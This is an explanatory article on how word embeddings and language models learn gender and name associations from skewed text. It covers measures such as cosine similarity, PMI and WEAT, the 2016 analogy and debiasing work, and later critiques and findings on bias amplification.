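# Gender and Name Bias Learned From Skewed Text, and When Models Amplify It

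## How models learn gender associations from text

Gender and name bias in language technology is a model's tendency to link words, jobs and traits with women, men or particular first names because the text it learned from contains such links. For example, a model that completes sentences may follow "the engineer said that" with "he" far more often than with "she". A model's training corpus is the text or labelled examples it learns from. Its gender association for a word is how much more strongly it links that word with one gender than the other.

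*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) drew wide attention to gender bias in language models by showing that a model trained on news articles had learned the stereotype in the paper's title. Later researchers studied systems that translate, write stories and rank job applicants. Their findings variously support the claims that a model reproduces a skew in its training text, that it amplifies the skew, or that a test measures either effect correctly. Distinguishing these claims requires some knowledge of how the models learn.

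### Word embeddings and cosine similarity

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A program learns the vector from the words that appear near that word in a corpus. The idea goes back to linguists of the 1950s, including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, who held that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, describe one popular method, the skip-gram algorithm of the word2vec software. The program first gives every word a random vector, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers. It then moves through the corpus with a small window, say two words on either side. On reaching "apricot" in "tablespoon of apricot jam", it treats "jam" as a true neighbour and draws a few random words, such as "Tolstoy", as false ones. It estimates the probability that a word c is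 a true neighbour of a word w as

P(true neighbour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · w))

Here c · w is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding up the results. The program adjusts the vectors so that the estimate rises for "jam" and falls for "Tolstoy", and repeats this across the whole corpus. At the end it discards the guessing task and keeps the vectors.

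Models learn gender associations without anyone labeling words as male or female. During training, two words that appear near the same words get similar vectors, even if the two never share a sentence. Jurafsky and Martin call this relationship second-order co-occurrence, as between "wrote" and "said". Words that appear near each other, such as "wrote" and "book", have first-order co-occurrence. If the sentences around "nurse" resemble those around "she" and "mother", their vectors will become similar.

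The usual measure of that resemblance is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Without the division by length, frequent words would score too high, because their vectors tend to be longer. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Jurafsky and Martin give an example using raw counts of how often a word appears near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia. The counts are (5, 3982, 3325) for "information", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (442, 8, 2) for "cherry". "Information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

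The gender score of "nurse" is its average cosine similarity to a list of women's words ("she", "her", "woman") minus its average cosine similarity to a matching list of men's words. A positive score means "nurse" is, on average, more similar to the women's words.

### Predicting the next word

A language model has a different task but learns from the same kind of evidence. It takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from the 2026 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again.

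During training, the model predicts each next word in an enormous corpus, and after each prediction the training program adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn a lot this way, including that peonies are flowers, that the square root of 4 is 2 and, after enough sentences like "The professor said that he", that professors go with male pronouns. Language models also contain embeddings, but these change with the surrounding words, while word2vec stores one fixed vector per word.

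A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches it to answer the way its developers want. In the narrow sense, the term means training on sample requests with their answers. Developers often add a stage that favours preferred answers over rejected ones, and another that rewards correct solutions to problems with checkable answers. Each stage uses different data, so a finished chatbot's gender associations may differ from its base model's.

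### Two kinds of imbalance

A corpus can be skewed because it mentions men more often than women, or because it uses different words around them. Suppose a corpus contains "she" 1,000 times and "he" 3,000 times, and three other words appear near these pronouns as follows.

| Word | Near "she" | Near "he" | Rate per "she" | Rate per "he" | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 60 | 90 | 6% | 3% | 2 |
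| engineer | 10 | 120 | 1% | 4% | 0.25 |
| tenant | 10 | 30 | 1% | 1% | 1 |

Representation imbalance means that one group appears in the data more often than another. For example, "tenant" appears near "he" three times as often as near "she", but only because "he" is three times as common. Association imbalance is a difference that remains after adjusting for how often each group appears. With that adjustment, "engineer" appears near "he" four times as often as near "she", and "nurse" appears near "she" twice as often as near "he", even though the raw count for "nurse" is higher with "he".

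Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is a standard way to make the correction. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Treat the 4,000 pronoun contexts as the whole corpus. "Nurse" appears in 150 of them, or 3.75%. Near "she" its rate is 6%, which gives a PMI of log(6 / 3.75) = 0.47 in natural logarithms; near "he" the rate is 3%, which gives log(3 / 3.75) = −0.22. The difference, 0.69, is the gender score. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, show that the word's own frequency cancels out of this subtraction, which leaves

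score = log [ p(word | women's words) / p(word | men's words) ]

The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio in the last column of the table, so a ratio of 2 gives a score of 0.69. In English Wikipedia, Valentini and colleagues obtained a score of 1.32 for "nurse", meaning the word was 3.73 times as likely to appear near women's words as near men's. Their method also gives a margin of error, which depends mostly on the smaller counts. For the invented "nurse" example, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.4 to 2.8.

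A cosine can't be interpreted so directly, and it may still be affected by word frequency even though it divides by vector length. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023), Valentini and colleagues found that embedding scores tend to rate frequent words as male. The scores still depended on frequency after the researchers randomly shuffled the words of the corpus, which removed any real associations. The PMI score did not vary with frequency in this way, though it leaned slightly male throughout.

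The correction applies to PMI scores but not to a language model's predictions. Of the 150 pronouns near "nurse" in the table, 90 are "he". If the same proportions held after the words "the nurse said that", a language model that matched its corpus perfectly would continue with "he" 60% of the time, while a PMI score computed from the same text would class "nurse" as a women's word. Both results are right because they measure different things. The PMI score reflects how likely the job is given the gender, while the language model estimates how likely the gender is given the job, which includes the full effect of the surplus of men.

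In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) counted pronouns in the Billion Word corpus, the training text of an early language model called ELMo. Male pronouns were three times as frequent as female ones and appeared near occupation words more often, whether the occupation was stereotypically male or female. The second finding alone does not establish an association imbalance, since a threefold surplus of male pronouns could produce it even if any given male pronoun were no more likely than a female one to appear near an occupation word.

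### Reporting bias

Another weakness of counts is that people do not write about events in proportion to how often they happen. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, named this discrepancy reporting bias. In roughly a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Phrases such as "my eyes" or "her eye" appeared about 18 million times, compared with 47,000 for the spleen. They trace the effect partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers say as much as is informative and leave out what the listener can assume, so people rarely mention that a man has two legs.

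Writers add "male" or "female" to an occupation when the gender is a surprise. Bolukbasi and colleagues observed that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" many times more frequent than "male quarterback". Someone who counted only these phrases would conclude that nursing is a more masculine occupation than playing quarterback. Yet "nurse" lies closer to words for women in the embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, which word2vec produced from Google News. They attribute this to second-order learning, in which the vector reflects all the contexts where "nurse" appears, not just the phrase "male nurse".

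That explanation probably underrates first-order counting. The Wikipedia score of 1.32 for "nurse" is also a first-order measure, and the list of men's words behind it includes "male". The score still leans towards women because Valentini and colleagues also counted pronouns and family words, and used a wider window. Gordon and Van Durme suggest why such words are better evidence. Writers can reveal what they take for granted in sentences about something else, as "both my legs hurt" reveals that people usually have two legs. Similarly, someone who writes "the nurse took off her coat" reveals the nurse's gender without trying to report it. Embeddings do handle sparse data better, because they can connect words that rarely appear together. But as Valentini and colleagues note, nobody can tell from a cosine whether an association came from words that appeared together or from a longer chain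 of shared neighbours.

### Reproduction, amplification and the reference point

A model reproduces a skew when the gender association in its output is about as strong as in its training data. Bias amplification means that the association in the output is stronger. Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, stress that an amplification score of zero does not make a model unbiased; it means that the predictions are exactly as biased as the data. A negative score means that the model dampens the skew. (Researchers have proposed several formulas, which differ in what they count.)

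A model can amplify a skew even if it has learned the proportions in its data correctly. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) gives the example of a set of images with twice as many nurses as doctors and nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A classifier that always chooses the more likely label will label everyone a nurse, raising the share of nurses from two-thirds to 100%. One that assigns labels at random in the learned proportions will keep the share at two-thirds. Similarly, with the invented counts for "nurse", a program that picks pronouns according to their probabilities writes "he" 60% of the time, while one that always picks the most probable pronoun writes "he" every time.

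Whether an output counts as exaggerated also depends on the reference point. If women make up 40% of the surveyors in a training corpus, 30% in a model's stories and 15% in the workforce, then men lead by 20, 40 and 70 percentage points respectively. The model would have doubled the gap in its training data but would still understate the gap in the workforce. The claim that a model amplifies gender bias therefore means little without a stated reference point.

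Published sources differ on whether word embeddings exaggerate gender gaps in employment. Jurafsky and Martin write that biases in embeddings are more exaggerated than in employment statistics, and they cite Garg and colleagues. But Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, present the close match between embedding scores and women's share of each occupation as a validation of the scores. They conclude that the scores track the size of that share, not just which gender is in the majority. A difference between two cosines is not a percentage, so someone has to choose a conversion before the two can be compared.

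Studies also define amplification differently. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared the output of OLMo, a language model with a public training corpus, with both that corpus and US labour statistics. Only 28 of 220 occupations leaned towards women in the paper's sample of the corpus. Women's share was lower there than in the workforce, and on average lower still in the base model's output. But the paper defines amplification as a rise in women's share between corpus and output, so a model that brought a male-dominated job closer to parity would count as amplifying under this definition and as dampening under most others.

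Choosing a reference point for measuring bias is partly a value judgment. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) makes this point about its own measure, for which US labour data are one possible baseline. It also warns against treating low amplification as evidence of fairness. For example, COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, shows almost no amplification, but its false alarms affect some groups more than others. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) also uses labour statistics as a reference point, but not as a target that models should match.

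### Why first names carry gender

Most of this also applies to names. Parents give many first names mainly to girls or mainly to boys, and a text that mentions Mary usually also uses "she" or "her". A model can therefore learn the gender of a name as it learns the gender of "nurse". Valentini and colleagues tested this on names shared by women and men, where the signal should be weakest. The names' gender scores in Wikipedia still correlated with the percentage of women among people with each name in US data, at 0.75 for two kinds of embedding and 0.78 for PMI (1 would be a perfect match).

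A name can introduce a gender association into a system even when the data doesn't state anyone's gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined a search for a computer science doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory offered 127 student pages that differed only in the names. Their embedding placed computing terms closer to men's names than to women's, so a search engine that relied on it would rank John's page above Mary's. Names also signal race, age and social class, so they indicate gender less cleanly than pronouns do.

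## 2016: analogies in word embeddings

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked with a public set of word2vec vectors that many programmers already used. Each of its 3 million English words and phrases had a vector of 300 numbers, learned from Google News articles. Professional journalists had written many of these articles, so one might have hoped for little gender bias. The team took the 50,000 most frequent entries and dropped those with capital letters, digits, punctuation or 20 or more characters. They scaled the remaining 26,377 vectors to length 1, so that the dot product of any two equals the cosine of the angle between them.

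Researchers had already found that such vectors could solve analogies. To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", a program computes king − man + woman and finds the word with the closest vector, "queen". With "computer programmer" in place of "king", it finds "homemaker". The paper takes its title from that answer, but most of its evidence comes from other methods, which have held up better.

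### The word pairs and their ratings

A puzzle with three given words lets the questioner decide which occupation to ask about. To avoid this, the team gave their program only "she" and "he" and had it search for pairs of words, x and y, that differ in the same way. Each pair received the score

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The cosine is high when the step from y to x points the same way as the step from "he" to "she". The distance threshold keeps the two words similar in other respects. For vectors of length 1, |x − y|² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y), so a distance of 1 or less means a cosine of at least 0.5, or an angle of at most 60 degrees. Without the threshold, the best partner for the vast majority of words would be "her", because "her" is much more feminine than an ordinary word. The threshold lets the program find pairs such as "nurse" and "surgeon" instead.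 The program kept the highest-scoring pairs, with at most one for each x.

The team then showed 150 pairs to US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Ten workers judged whether each pair made sense as an analogy and reflected a gender stereotype. At least half the raters considered 72 of the pairs gender-appropriate, including "queen–king" and "sister–brother". The team classed 29 others as stereotypes, such as "sewing–carpentry", "nurse–surgeon" and "cupcakes–pizzas". All ten raters saw a stereotype in "midwife–doctor".

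The paper gives five votes as the cut-off for both figures, but its table of votes shows 29 pairs with six or more stereotype votes and nine more with exactly five. Therefore, 29 pairs count as stereotyped if a majority must agree, and 38 if half is enough.

Either way, these pairs show that the direction from "he" to "she" picks up stereotypes as well as definitions. But they are the extremes of a search through almost 350 million possible pairs, so they don't measure how common stereotypes are in the rest of the vocabulary.

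### Occupations and the gender direction

The team also projected each occupation onto the she–he direction by taking the dot product of its vector with a vector of length 1 pointing that way. The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian and socialite. Those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher and captain.

Crowd workers also rated how stereotypically female or male each occupation was. The rank correlation between their ratings and the projections was 0.51, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The paper calls this strong, but one ranking accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

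The team repeated the projection with vectors that GloVe, a different algorithm, had learned from a crawl of the web. The two sets of occupation scores had a correlation of 0.81, so the pattern is not unique to Google News or word2vec. Part of it could still come from a flaw that the methods share, such as the tendency to score frequent words as male that Valentini and colleagues later reported.

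A single pair of words captures gender imprecisely because the words can have other meanings. "Man" can also mean humankind, a verb ("man the station") or an exclamation, and "grandfather" can mean to exempt something from a new rule. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man, mother–father and Mary–John. They subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction, which they called the gender direction, g, accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. No direction stands out this way among ten random vectors.

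The team also tested each of the ten pairs on words that crowd workers had suggested, some female or male by definition ("waitress", "menswear") and others by stereotype ("sewing", "football"). A word counted as female if it was closer to the female member of the pair. The she–he pair classified 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped words correctly. The first-name pair Mary–John was nearly as accurate on the stereotyped words, at 87%, but classified only 75% of the definitional words correctly, the lowest figure of the ten.

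Scores from a single pair can be unstable. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 professions with each of the ten pairs separately. Only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way with every pair. One measure classed "surgeon" as male with she–he and as female with woman–man. Even with she–he alone, "surgeon" could come out male and "surgeons" female. The differences between the paired words had an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, which is high for this embedding but low enough that words near the middle can change sides. This instability is a bigger problem for the occupation ranking, which uses only she–he, than for g, which averages over ten pairs to reduce such noise.

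### Direct and indirect bias

With g in hand, the team could summarize the bias of a whole set of words. They took a set N of words that should be neutral and defined

DirectBias = (1 / |N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

The sum runs over all words w in N, and |N| is the number of words. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 0, any overlap with the gender direction counts in full, which might suit college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable. At c = 1, the result is the average absolute value of the cosine, which was 0.08 for 327 occupations.

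The paper takes 0.08 as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. But two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046, so 0.08 is less than twice what chance would give. This comparison is rough, because word vectors are not spread evenly in all directions. The average also does not show extremes such as "nurse" and "receptionist", and it does not show which gender a word leans towards because it uses absolute values.

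Direct bias is an association between a neutral word and explicitly gendered ones. Indirect bias is an association between two neutral words that arises from gender. For example, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because texts associate both receptionists and softball with women. Deleting every gendered word from the vocabulary would not change these distances.

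To estimate how much of a similarity comes from gender, the team compared it before and after removing the gender direction:

β(w, v) = [w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (|w⊥| |v⊥|)] / (w · v)

Here w⊥ is w minus its component along g. A β of 0 means that gender contributes nothing to the similarity, and a β of 1 means that it accounts for all of it. The following five occupations were furthest towards "softball" on the line between the two sports.

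| Occupation | Share of its similarity to "softball" due to gender (β) |
|---|---|
| pitcher | −1% |
| bookkeeper | 20% |
| receptionist | 67% |
| registered nurse | 29% |
| waitress | 35% |

"Pitcher" is close to "softball" because softball has pitchers, while two-thirds of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" disappears when the gender direction, g, is removed. The paper acknowledges that it had no independent way to establish how much of a similarity is truly due to gender. Many words that lean toward the same gender are also related for other reasons, as "mathematician" and "geometry" are. β also detects only the part of a gender association that lies along g, a limitation that became important when others tested the removal method.

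### A hypothetical case of amplification

The paper warns repeatedly that word embeddings can amplify bias but does not measure amplification. Its main illustration is the imagined search in which John's page outranks Mary's. Earlier research had shown that word vectors could improve web search, but the team did not test this example on a search engine.

The mechanism is plausible because a ranking turns any difference in scores, however small, into an order, just as always choosing the more likely label exaggerates a majority. If the pages were otherwise identical, a slightly higher score for "John" would put his page first every time.

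The paper's measurements compare the embedding with people's stereotypes (the crowd ratings) and with another embedding (the correlation of 0.81), but not with its training data. To show amplification, the team would have needed to count gender associations in the Google News articles. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, later made such a comparison for Wikipedia and found amplification for stereotyped words but not for most others.

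### The answer that the program could not give

In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) explain the best-known criticism of the analogies, which is that the usual analogy program never returns a word from the question. Given "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", it skips "man", "woman" and "doctor" when it searches for the nearest word, so it can't return the unbiased answer, "doctor". The researchers changed the code to allow such answers and reran several famous examples on the Google News vectors.

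| Question | Usual program | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The new answers, such as "doctor", do not prove that the embedding is neutral, because the test also misses real gender differences. The vectors for "man" and "woman" are so similar that subtracting one and adding the other gives a point close to the starting word, which often remains the nearest word. When Nissim and colleagues allowed input words as answers on a standard set of analogies, accuracy fell from 74% to 21%, with answers such as "man is to king as woman is to king".

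The analogy in the paper's title, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", is nonetheless weak evidence of gender bias. It came from the standard analogy program, which cannot return "computer programmer" as its answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the program returned "homemaker" because the two terms have similar vectors, with a cosine of 0.50 against an average of 0.13 for random pairs. They found that the same program completes "man is to apple as woman is to" with "apples", which has nothing to do with gender. Similarity may not be the whole explanation, since on its own it would select the word closest to "computer programmer", which may not be "homemaker". But we cannot tell from a single answer how much is due to similarity and how much to gender.

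Bolukbasi and colleagues knew about the exclusion. They explain in their appendix that the program often returns a near-synonym of the input word, and that it can then produce both an analogy and its exact opposite. This was one reason they designed the pair score.

That score also never pairs a word with itself, because x − y would then be zero and have no direction. This restriction does little harm here, because the program's task was to find two different but similar words whose difference runs most nearly parallel to she–he. The objection therefore undermines the title analogy, but not the finding that raters saw stereotypes in 29 of the 150 pairs. It also doesn't affect the occupation correlations, the gender direction or the direct-bias figure, since none of them involves an analogy program. If the program could not return "doctor" before or after the removal, the objection does affect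 one illustration of the team's removal method, in which the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changes from "nurse" to "physician".

The pair score has a different weakness in that its results depend on the settings. Nissim and colleagues used it to find a partner for "doctor", with man–woman as the seed pair. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the answer was "doctors" at a distance threshold of 0.8, "nurse" at 0.9, "midwife" at 1.0 and "woman" at 1.2. With 100,000 words, it was "gynecologist" at every listed threshold from 0.8 to 1.2. "Gynecologist" is the 51,839th most frequent entry, just outside the 50,000-word vocabulary used in 2016. "Computer programmer" is the 57,255th, so the pair in the 2016 paper's title could not have appeared among the 150.

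Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that the pair score simply returns similar words, because it requires x and y to have a cosine of exactly 0.5. They misread the threshold, which sets a maximum distance, so the cosine must be at least 0.5. Pairs that meet this threshold are then ranked by the direction of the difference between their two word vectors.

Nissim and colleagues also warn about choosing questions and answers to fit an expectation. In a 2019 paper on racial bias that they describe, Manzini and colleagues accidentally put their questions to the program in reverse. Manzini and colleagues still found examples to report, including one that in fact associated white people with crime and Black people with the police. The critics consider bias in embeddings real and serious, but they think analogies are a poor way to detect it.

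### Removing the gender direction

The 2016 paper also proposed a way to remove gender bias from an embedding without retraining it. The method first requires a list of words that should keep their gender. The team used dictionary definitions to choose 218 gender-specific words, such as "queen" and "grandfather". A classifier trained on these words then extended the list to 6,449 of the 3 million entries, and the method treats all the others as neutral.

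The first change to the vectors, called neutralizing, subtracts from each neutral word its component along g and restores the vector to length 1:

new w = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

In an invented embedding with three numbers per word, the gender direction g is (1, 0, 0), and words with a positive gender component lean towards women. If "babysit" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), its gender component is 0.6. Subtracting that component leaves (0, 0.64, 0.48), which has length 0.8, and dividing by 0.8 gives (0, 0.8, 0.6).

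Neutralizing can still leave "babysit" closer to "grandmother" or to "grandfather", because those two words may differ in more than gender. Suppose their vectors are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and that before neutralizing, "babysit" has a cosine of 0.86 with "grandmother" and 0.64 with "grandfather". After neutralizing, the cosines are 0.48 and 0.80, so the bias is now toward "grandfather".

The next operation, equalizing, deals with this by making the members of a pair identical except for gender:

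1. Average the two vectors, which gives (0.4, 0.8, 0).
2. Remove the gender component from the average, which leaves (0, 0.8, 0). Both words receive this shared part.
3. Give the words equal and opposite gender components, large enough to restore each to length 1. The size is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6.

"Grandmother" becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "grandfather" becomes (−0.6, 0.8, 0). "Babysit" now has a cosine of 0.64 with both. Every neutralized word is likewise equally similar to the two words in any equalized pair.

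Equalizing can erase useful differences. For example, people speak of grandfathering a regulation but not of grandmothering one. The team also tried a softer method that preserves more of the original similarities, but it removed less of the bias.

The full method reduced the share of generated pairs that most raters considered stereotypes from 19% to 6%. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed; one went from 62.3 to 62.4 and another from 54.5 to 54.1. On the line between softball and football, "receptionist" and "waitress" dropped out of the top five at the softball end, and "infielder" and "major leaguer" moved up, although "bookkeeper" stayed.

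The fall from 19% to 6% is less impressive because the test uses nearly the same direction that the method removes. Neutral words no longer have a component along g, so they are unlikely to form high-scoring pairs with one another. Most of the remaining stereotyped pairs, such as "hostess–bartender" and "ballerina–dancer", include a word on the gender-specific list.

The list was also unreliable. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that its extended version included "wolf cub" but not "godfather". In their test, 80% of strongly gendered stereotypical analogies remained after bias was removed using the 2016 list, compared with 37% when they chose the words by a different rule.

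### The groupings that survive

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether word vectors still contained gender information after the gender direction was removed. They took the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning words from the original embedding, excluding words that are gendered by definition. They then used an algorithm to sort the words into two clusters by vector similarity, without giving it gender labels. The clusters matched the original leanings of 99.9% of the words before removal and 92.5% after, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

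A classifier could also recover the words' gender leanings. Gonen and Goldberg trained one on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 98.3% on the original vectors and 88.9% after removal. They obtained similar results for a 2018 method by Zhao and colleagues, which trains new vectors and confines most of the gender information to one number in each, which users can discard. With this method, the clusters matched the words' leanings in 85.6% of cases, and the classifier's accuracy was 96.5%.

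Removing the gender component barely changes the similarities between neutral words. In the invented embedding, suppose "receptionist" is (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) and becomes (0, 0.6, 0.8) after neutralizing. Its cosine with "babysit" falls only from 0.97 to 0.96. In the real embedding, an occupation with the average cosine of 0.08 has less than 1% of its squared length along the gender direction g, so subtracting that component moves it very little. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

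Gonen and Goldberg also measured a word's bias by the share of its 100 nearest neighbours that originally leaned male or female. Among professions, this measure's correlation with the original gender score was 0.75 before the gender direction was removed and 0.61 after.

Some of this grouping is legitimate. The most female-leaning words in the cluster test included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning included "rookie" and "training camp". An algorithm could separate these words by subject matter alone. Bolukbasi and colleagues had set out to preserve similarities among words within stereotyped categories, such as fashion or football. The 92.5% result therefore does not measure how much unjustified bias remains.

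But the risk Gonen and Goldberg describe does not depend on why the words are grouped. Suppose an employer trains a program on past hiring decisions that favoured men. The program could learn to prefer words typical of men's résumés and apply that preference to similar words, even if no vector has a component along g. Removing the gender direction does not prevent this, though it hides the bias from the usual measure. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest why. They proved that projection works under certain conditions, but only with respect to the word pairs that define the direction.

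Later methods removed more gender information. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier, which separates groups with a flat boundary, to detect gender in GloVe vectors. They removed the direction it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this 35 times. By the end, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still reached 85.0%. The team concluded that gender information spans dozens to hundreds of directions.

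Removing a better-chosen direction can achieve nearly as much in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports an experiment that removed only the difference between the average vectors of female-leaning and male-leaning words. Clusters then had almost no relation to gender, with an agreement score of 0.53%, but a neural network still identified gender with 81.6% accuracy. Much of the gender information can therefore remain even when the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg found disappear. Saillenfest and Lemberger's *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still describes hiding a concept from such networks as a largely open problem.

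Incomplete removal can still change a model's behaviour. Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied a related method to language models that screened job applicants, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They located gender and race directions inside each model and shifted every applicant's component along those directions to the midpoint between the groups, because setting it to zero had damaged some models. Before this change, realistic prompts produced gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, in favour of women and Black applicants. Afterwards, the gaps were usually under 1% and always below 2.5%.

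Researchers still use projection to measure bias. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch language model whose word vectors change with the sentence, and used a linear classifier to find a gender direction. They projected the vectors for professions in sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber") onto it. The vectors matched the stated gender far less often when that gender went against the stereotype, even though the pronoun was only a few words away.

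## Association tests that use names, from 2017

An analogy program returns one word at a time, so a single odd answer can carry too much weight. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), compared whole groups of words instead, using word lists from psychology. Their method, the Word Embedding Association Test or WEAT, became the most common association test for word vectors. An August 2016 draft by the same team, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, sets out the mathematics and results in detail. (Caliskan's name there is Caliskan-Islam.)

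### From reaction times to cosines

The test was based on the Implicit Association Test, which Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. Participants sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In one round, they press one key for flowers and pleasant words and the other for insects and unpleasant words. In another round, the pairings are reversed. Most people are faster in the first round, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a measure of how strongly people associate flowers with pleasantness.

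Psychologists still dispute what the scores mean. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes a shift away from treating them as measures of hidden personal attitudes. On a newer view, people automatically learn to associate things that occur together around them, including words. If so, a program that learns only from which words occur together should learn similar associations.

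An embedding has no reaction times, so Caliskan and her co-authors used cosine similarity in their place. The test needs two groups of target words, X and Y, such as men's and women's names, and two groups of attribute words, A and B, such as career and family words. Each name w gets the score

s(w) = average cosine of w with A − average cosine of w with B

The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum in Y. The effect size is

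d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s over all the names

Suppose that six names have the following invented cosines.

| Name | Average cosine with career words | Average cosine with family words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Paul | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Mike | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Amy | 0.20 | 0.27 | −0.07 |
| Lisa | 0.21 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| Sarah | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

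The men's scores add up to 0.14 and the women's to −0.08, so the test statistic is 0.22. The two averages differ by 0.073 and the standard deviation is 0.051, which gives an effect size of 1.43.

A permutation test then estimates how likely such a result would be if the grouping by gender made no difference. There are 20 ways to divide six names into a first and a second group of three. Only one of them, which swaps Mike and Sarah, gives a statistic above 0.22, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With eight names in each group, as in the real career test, there are 12,870 divisions.

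The effect size can't exceed 2, which it reaches when all the names within each group have the same score. It measures how cleanly the groups separate, not how large the difference in cosines is. Dividing every score in the table by ten would change neither the effect size nor the p-value.

### Results for names, jobs and race

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied the test to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. They took every word list from earlier psychological studies, so they could not pick words to suit their argument. The table's effect sizes for people come from those studies.

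| Groups compared | Attributes | People | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European-American and African-American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Men's and women's names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Men's and women's words | Mathematics, arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Men's and women's words | Science, arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

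The career test used names such as John, Paul, Amy and Lisa, with words such as "executive", "salary", "home" and "wedding". The team warns against comparing the effect sizes, which were 1.81 for the word vectors and 0.72 for people. The figure for people reflects variation among 38,797 participants. An embedding resembles an average over everyone who wrote the text, so its effect size depends only on variation among 16 names.

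In the tests for racial bias, the team had to drop African-American names that were too rare in the corpus, along with an equal number of European-American names chosen at random. They also tested the names from a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers and found that applicants with European-American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. The European-American names were closer to pleasant words than the African-American names were, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the list of pleasant words. The team treated this closeness as a stand-in for an interview invitation. They did not test a hiring program, however, and later researchers found only weak links between embedding scores and how systems behave.

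*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeated the comparison with longer lists of emotional words. It found the race difference again, but no clear difference in positive or negative emotion between men's and women's names. In these vectors, gender seems to be associated more with roles and subjects than with general approval.

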